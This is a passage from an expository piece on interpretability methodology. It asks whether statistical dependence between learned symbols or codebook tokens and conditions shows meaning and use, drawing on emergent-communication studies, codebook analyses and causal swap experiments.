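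Controlled recordings could separate the effects of context. Adding 20, 40 or 60 milliseconds of silence before a sentence would move the window boundaries without changing the pronunciation. Encoding a word with and without the preceding speech, as Liu and colleagues did with their slices, would measure how much the encoder depends on earlier sound. If either change replaced most of the tokens for a phoneme, finding different tokens for it in different sentences would no longer be good evidence of different allophones.

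## From statistical dependence to meaning and use

A researcher who finds that a symbol occurs mostly with archery may want to conclude that it represents archery. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The symbol depends on the action.
2. The dependence does not come from a confounder such as daylight.
3. Inputs that share the symbol resemble each other in a way that carries over to new inputs.
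4. Some part of the system responds to the symbol.
5. The response suits archery in particular.

Tests of independence address the first premise, and stratified tests and controlled inputs address the second. The other three need different evidence.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes similar criteria for language models. According to the summaries in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025), a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

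### Reassigning inputs at random

Suppose there are 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 of each digit, and a ten-entry codebook gives each digit its own symbol. A researcher then reassigns the images to symbols at random, keeping 100 images per symbol. The symbol S still carries as much information as before about which image X it came from. Each image has exactly one symbol in both cases, so H(S | X) is zero and I(S; X) equals H(S), which is 3.32 bits because a symbol narrows 1,000 images down to 100.

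A receiver that had memorised the assignment could use even the random symbols. If it had to pick the original from two images, it would guess only when both had the same symbol, so it would be right about 95% of the time with either codebook.

But the 100 images that share a symbol no longer have anything else in common. The mutual information between symbol and digit falls from 3.32 bits to almost zero (the plug-in estimate would average about 0.06 bits by chance), and nobody could predict the symbol of a new image. Information about which input produced a symbol is therefore not evidence that the symbol has meaning. Anyone who claims that symbols are informative has to specify which property of the input they are informative about.

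Testing the symbols against digit labels would detect the random reassignment, but not a milder version that exchanges symbols only among inputs under the same condition. In the invented table, 40 of the 100 inputs under A have symbol 1. If exchanging symbols within A gave symbol 1 to a different 40, all eight counts would stay the same, and so would χ², the mutual information and the distances between the rows. These statistics therefore can't show whether the 40 inputs share a further property, such as slow movement, or only condition A.

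### Semantic consistency

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, define a property that random assignment destroys. They study a sender that turns an input X into a message m for a receiver. The sender is semantically consistent if inputs with the same message vary less than inputs in general:

Σ P(m) Var[X | m] < Var[X]

Var is the average squared distance from the mean.

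This is a weak requirement. The left side can never exceed the right, and the two are equal only if the average input is the same for every message. Randomly assigning 1,000 images to ten symbols would explain about 9/999, or 0.9%, of the variance on average. Comparing the size of the reduction with that from random assignment is therefore more informative than checking whether the inequality holds.

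Whether training produces consistent messages depends on the task. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has to reproduce the input from the message alone. Its best guess is the average of all inputs with that message, and the remaining squared error is their variance. Training the sender therefore minimises the left side of the inequality, which k-means also minimises. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal sender is semantically consistent if the receiver can compute any function and at least one available sender is consistent.

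In a discrimination game, the receiver has to pick the input from a set of candidates. With one distractor, the best receiver is certain if the two candidates have different messages and has to guess if they have the same one. The average loss is therefore proportional to the probability that two random inputs share a message:

Σ P(m)²

The loss depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a random assignment into equal groups minimizes it. Optimal performance therefore does not guarantee consistency.

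Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on both games, with messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The images showed either coloured shapes or handwritten digits. For a baseline, they reassigned the images to messages at random while keeping the number of images for each message the same.

| Images and game | Messages used | Target found among 41 (%) | Variance within messages | Same, random assignment | Reduction (%) |
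|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32 | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48 |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62 | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18 |
| Digits, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88 | 372 | 1,030 | 64 |
| Digits, discrimination | 402 | 79 | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31 |

The random baseline is necessary because the test set of shapes had only 896 images, so randomly assigning them to 307 messages is enough to explain about a third of the variance.

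The discrimination agents found the target about twice as often as the reconstruction agents on shapes, but their messages were less consistent. Task success is therefore a poor measure of whether messages group similar inputs. Still, the discrimination agents' messages were more consistent than random ones. The proof shows only that an arbitrary code can be optimal, and training may not find one.

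The sender's image encoder probably helped, because Ben Zion and colleagues had trained it to reconstruct images and then frozen its weights. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) trained vision networks to represent objects of the same colour, size or shape as similar, and found that this can affect messages. Ben Zion and colleagues also used the frozen encoder's vectors to measure the distances between images, which may have favoured the reconstruction game.

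The result depends on the kind of similarity measured, as a third group of agents shows. These agents played a discrimination game in which every distractor showed a different digit from the target. Their messages reduced the variance by only 24%, the least of the three games on digits. But they improved most over the random baseline on purity, the share of images that show the most common digit for their message. The messages grouped images by digit more than by appearance, so the right score depends on which kind of similarity matters to the researcher.

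Semantic consistency also ignores similarity between messages. Ben Zion and colleagues call a sender spatially meaningful if inputs with similar messages are closer together than inputs in general. They prove that the reconstruction game leads to this property if the receiver is accurate enough and small changes in the message change its output only slightly. The discrimination game does not guarantee it. Their experiment, which forced messages into five clusters, was inconclusive. The clusters reduced the variance more for reconstruction than for discrimination on shapes (4.4% versus 2.9%), but less on digits (6.8% versus 9.2%).

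These results concern whole messages. A VQ-VAE is also trained to reconstruct its input, but its decoder receives many codes at once, so the proof does not show that inputs sharing one of those codes are similar.

### Messages that predicted actions but had almost no effect

In these games, the receiver cannot succeed without the message. When agents have other information to act on, informative messages may have no effect. Lowe and colleagues showed this in 2019 with agents that could exchange messages before playing a matrix game.

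In a matrix game, two agents choose actions at the same time, and each has a table of its rewards for every pair of actions. Lowe and colleagues used games with two, four or eight actions per agent and four, six or ten possible messages. The agents' interests overlapped only partly, and both agents saw both tables. One agent, chosen at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted.

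Besides positive signaling, Lowe and colleagues define positive listening, which occurs when some message changes the other agent's behaviour. They measure positive signaling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

With a fixed reward table, the agents did not learn to signal. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, speaker consistency was zero. Lowe and colleagues then drew new rewards at random for every round, which made it harder to predict what the other agent would do. Speaker consistency rose to 0.20 nats with two actions, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight. Speaker consistency cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, which is at most 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats respectively. Random messages scored no more than 0.016 nats. In some runs, a plot of messages against actions clearly showed that an agent's messages signaled its next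 action.

To test whether the agents' speaker consistency arose because they had learned to inform each other, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. These agents had no reason to signal, yet their speaker consistency was about the same.

| Speaker consistency (nats) | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
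| Messages replaced before arrival | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer not trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards hardly changed either. With two actions, for instance, they averaged 1.43 with normal training and 1.42 with replaced messages.

The other two experiments in the table show where the dependence came from. Each agent computed its messages and actions from the same hidden layer, using separate output layers. To choose actions well, the network had to arrange its hidden vectors so that a linear layer could separate situations calling for different actions. The message layer was also linear, so even with random weights it tended to give different messages in those situations. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for messages and actions, most of the dependence disappeared. They say it disappeared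 completely, but about a quarter remained in the games with four actions.

The agents had little to gain from listening because the reward tables already contained most of the information the message could provide. Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an agent's action from the information available to its opponent, and leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the classifiers' accuracy.

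Giving the agents a memory of the previous five rounds and a different training algorithm did not change the pattern. With two actions, speaker consistency was 0.17 with normal training, 0.20 with replaced messages and 0.02 with separate networks.

### The causal influence of a message

Instantaneous coordination measures listening as the mutual information between a message and the receiver's next action, rather than the sender's, but it can miss listening completely. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its action and the receiver always chooses the best response. In half the games, the best response to message 1 is action 1, and in the other half it is action 2. Across all games, each message accompanies the two actions equally often, so the mutual information is zero even though the receiver relies on the message every time.

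Lowe and colleagues therefore propose the causal influence of communication (CIC), which they calculate separately in each game:

1. Generate a new game and show both agents the rewards.
2. Find the probability p(m) that the sender would send each possible message.
3. Insert each message into the receiver's input, leave everything else unchanged, and record the probability p(a | m) of each action.
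4. Compute the mutual information between message and action from p(m) p(a | m).
5. Average the results over many games.

For example, suppose two messages are equally likely, and the receiver chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 after one message and 0.1 after the other. The influence in this game is 0.53 bits. If the next game reverses the two probabilities, the influence is still 0.53 bits, but instantaneous coordination over the two games is zero.

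CIC can also be zero when the receiver is able to respond to different messages. If the sender always sends the same message, the others have probability zero, so how the receiver would respond to them does not affect CIC.

The messages had almost no effect on the receivers, though receivers in the smallest games were not completely unresponsive. The published averages for influence are 1.408 with two actions, 1.797 with four and 2.303 with eight, but the calculation apparently adds a constant to the mutual information. The minimum values, which occur when the message has no effect, are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of the numbers of messages (4, 6 and 10). Subtracting these minimums leaves an average influence of 0.022, 0.005 and practically 0 nats. The influence was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of the games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight.

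Lowe and colleagues warn against testing for listening by removing the messages from a trained system. Neural networks may fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as an all-zero message, even if the original messages never contained useful information. They recommend training a separate system without communication and comparing the rewards. The same caution applies to replacing all of Mimi's first-codebook tokens with one constant.

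### Later tests of signaling and listening

*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) still uses the distinction. It measures positive signaling by applying representational similarity analysis to messages and the positions of a point in the environment. Unlike speaker consistency, this measure gives higher scores to messages that preserve spatial relations. The paper also compares the agents' performance with and without communication.

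In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to numbers with no agreed meaning. Two copies of a model exchanged sequences of ten numbers and then chose whether to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Buscemi and colleagues measured the mutual information between an agent's choice and the most frequent number in the message it received. To build the null distribution, they swapped whole messages between runs, which keeps the run as the unit of observation.

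In games with a single round, dependence was significant at the 5% level in 21 of 60 tests when the models were told to communicate. When software supplied random numbers instead, none of 53 tests was significant. But dependence was significant in 23 of 57 tests when the models were told to produce random numbers without any communicative purpose. The dependence therefore does not show that the sender was trying to convey anything.

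It may not always show listening either. The first agent sends a message, the second replies, and both see the full exchange before acting. If the second agent copies the first agent's numbers, and the first agent acts in line with its own message, then the first agent's action will statistically depend on the reply even if the reply doesn't influence it. Exchanging messages between runs breaks this link in the shuffled data, so the test would still reject independence. Replacing the reply just before the first agent acts, as when calculating CIC, would rule out this explanation.

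### A codebook in Crafter

Lowe and colleagues' agents sent messages that people could interpret but that had almost no effect. A system can also depend on codes that people struggle to interpret individually. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) studies IRIS, an agent, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS converts each image into several codes from a codebook of 512. A transformer learns to use these codes to predict how the game will develop, and a decoder turns codes back into images.

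Eaton and colleagues wanted to know whether each code corresponded to something recognisable, such as water or grass. They collected 127,434 steps of play from 714 episodes and measured each code's consistency as follows:

1. Use Grad-CAM, a method based on activations and gradients, to produce a heatmap of the image regions most relevant to the code, with the other codes masked.
2. Crop the image to the regions with high values.
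3. Convert each crop into a vector with ResNet50, an image classifier trained on photographs.
4. Average the cosine similarity between these vectors and the code's mean vector.

Most codes scored only slightly higher than the average for randomly chosen crops, and few were clearly consistent. One code mostly picked out stone, another grass, a third water, and a fourth the numbers in the player's inventory. Many others had crops with no common theme.

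Combinations of codes looked more promising but were rare. Codes 344 and 424 appeared together in only about 0.1% of observations. When they did, the crops for each were very consistent. However, all of these observations came from a single episode, where successive images are nearly the same, so they are weak evidence of a general meaning.

Eaton and colleagues conclude that vector quantisation alone does not make such a model interpretable. They suggest two reasons. First, training requires the codes to reconstruct the image together, so no single code has to isolate an object. Second, the encoder is deep enough for each vector to depend on the whole image, so a code can vary with something far from the place it seems to describe.

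The method also has limits. Eaton and colleagues discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they contained only zeros, and the remaining 10% may not be typical. A classifier trained on photographs may measure similarity poorly for small crops of game graphics. The method favors codes with few crops, because each crop is included in the mean vector it is compared with. A code might also track a property that no crop can show, such as whether it is night or whether two objects are close together. Testing codes against the game's record of objects and conditions would help detect such properties.

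The results therefore show that most codes lack a consistent local appearance. These codes may still depend on the game's contents and be useful to the agent, since the transformer makes its predictions from them.

### Changing the symbols

A researcher can test use directly by replacing one symbol with another and observing what happens. Small changes to the vector are not enough for a quantised system. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found that continuous changes had little measurable effect in a VQ-VAE, because the quantiser moved the altered values back to the nearest codebook entry. The paper proposes swapping codebook indices instead.

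An index may have a particular meaning in only one trained network. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) studied Moto, a system that describes the change between two frames of robot video with eight tokens from a codebook of 128. Two training runs with different random seeds gave nearly unrelated codes for the same 10,240 tokens. Even after the best possible renumbering, only 4.1% of the codes agreed, compared with 3.9% for random pairings. Both runs still reconstructed the frames well. The runs also differed in length, and the eight tokens together may still have carried similar information.

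Running the same trained network in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed 74% of Moto's tokens. In one check, this switch changed a robot's predicted arm actions by 60% of their magnitude. The lower precision also affected the component that converts tokens into actions, so the tokens may not account for the whole change. Even a large effect from the tokens would show only that the robot's actions depend on them, not that a particular token stands for a particular movement.

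A swap is more informative if it produces an effect that the researcher predicted. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports such swaps in models that reason with continuous vectors instead of words. It paired problems that ended with the same input but had different intermediate results, and so different answers. Replacing the first problem's vector with the second's at the start of the reasoning produced the second problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The same swap at the fifth reasoning step did so in only 0.5%. A single test at that step would have wrongly suggested that the model did not use the intermediate result.

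*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) illustrates the controls such a test needs. The study examined a language model that mentioned several candidate answers while reasoning. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the study replaced its hidden state with one from just before it mentioned a different candidate. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next. When the replacement came from another mention of the same candidate, the model still mentioned that candidate in 98.2% of cases, and a meaningless change of the same size had almost no effect. Swapping in a different candidate's state changed the final answer little, though the experiment was exploratory and could not rule out an influence. A state can therefore affect the next few words without having a comparable effect on the final answer, so a claim that a model uses a state has to specify which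 outcome the state affects.

A system may also make almost no use of what it computes, which is the kind of failure Lowe and colleagues warned about. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) studied models that produce hidden vectors as intermediate steps in reasoning about images. Replacing these vectors with random noise hardly changed the answers. When the vectors were set close to zero, performance dropped sharply in one version of the model, but only because it began to repeat itself.

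Some symbols have both meaning and use. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced one number in a language model's written working for multiplication problems, and the later results often changed as they should given the new number. But the model had already learned what digits mean from human writing. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a case closer to learned codes, describes changes in a language model's hidden vectors as sums of a few learned directions. In one model, deleting the active directions had a median effect of 0.290 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.002 for inactive directions and −0.013 for shuffled codes. The pattern held in all seven model families tested. However, these codes combine several directions with different strengths, so they are not categories like codebook entries.

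A symbol with a stable meaning should also have the same effect in different contexts. *CLAW* (2026) tests this for a model that predicts video from continuous descriptions of actions. It transfers a description from one scene to another in which the same action takes place and measures how well the model predicts the new scene. A description that just contains a copy of the next frame would work well in the original scene but fail in the new one. A model that does not use the descriptions can also score well, so *CLAW* separately checks that randomly chosen descriptions make the predictions worse.

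For a codebook, a researcher could combine these ideas as follows:

1. On one set of inputs, find symbols that track A and symbols that track B.
2. In new inputs under A, replace a symbol that tracks A with one that tracks B, and predict the effect on the output beforehand.
3. As controls, substitute another symbol that tracks A, and a symbol whose codebook vector is equally far away but tracks neither condition.
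4. Repeat the swaps in different contexts and count each input as one observation.

If only the symbols that track B move the output towards B, this is evidence that the system uses them to distinguish A from B. A weak result is harder to interpret, because the system may use several symbols together or get the same information elsewhere.

### Whether a symbol can be wrong

Counting cannot settle whether a symbol meets Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation. Suppose a symbol occurs 90 times under A and 10 times under B. It may stand for A and be wrong ten times, or it may stand for some other property that all 100 inputs share and never be wrong. The mutual information is the same in both cases. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes this objection to accounts of representation based on mutual information, which do not allow for a state being wrong.

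How the system uses the symbol can help to decide. If a later part of the system treats all 100 inputs as A, and the system fails at its task on the ten that are B, then the symbol being wrong on those ten would explain the failures. If the system does equally well on all 100, the symbol more plausibly stands for the shared property.

Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires this much. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of explaining representation as carrying information, the way smoke carries information about fire. On such theories, a symbol that tracks a condition may meet the main requirement. *Representation in large language models* argues that the possibility of misrepresentation need not be a separate criterion. For engineering, it seems better to report tracking and the effects of interventions separately, because a symbol that tracks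 a condition but affects nothing does little to help predict what the system will do.

### Dependence as a first screen

Tests of dependence are still useful. They need only recorded symbols and labels, whereas an intervention needs access to the running system. They can also put an upper limit on what a symbol could contribute. By the data-processing inequality, if part of a system receives only one symbol, its output cannot carry more information about the condition than the symbol does. In the invented experiment, the upper limit on the mutual information was 0.06 bits, so such an output could not carry much more than that about A and B.

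This argument fails if the system reads several symbols together. Two symbols can each be independent of the condition and still determine it jointly, for example if they match under A and differ under B. In the example of truthful announcements, the receiver also combines the message with the rewards. A screen therefore has to cover the combinations of symbols and the contexts available to the rest of the system.

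A researcher can also use dependence to choose which interventions to try. Mimi's first codebook has 2,048 entries, so there are more than two million possible pairs to swap. The table of counts shows which symbols occur mostly under A and which occur mostly under B, so the researcher can predict which swaps will change the output and in which direction.
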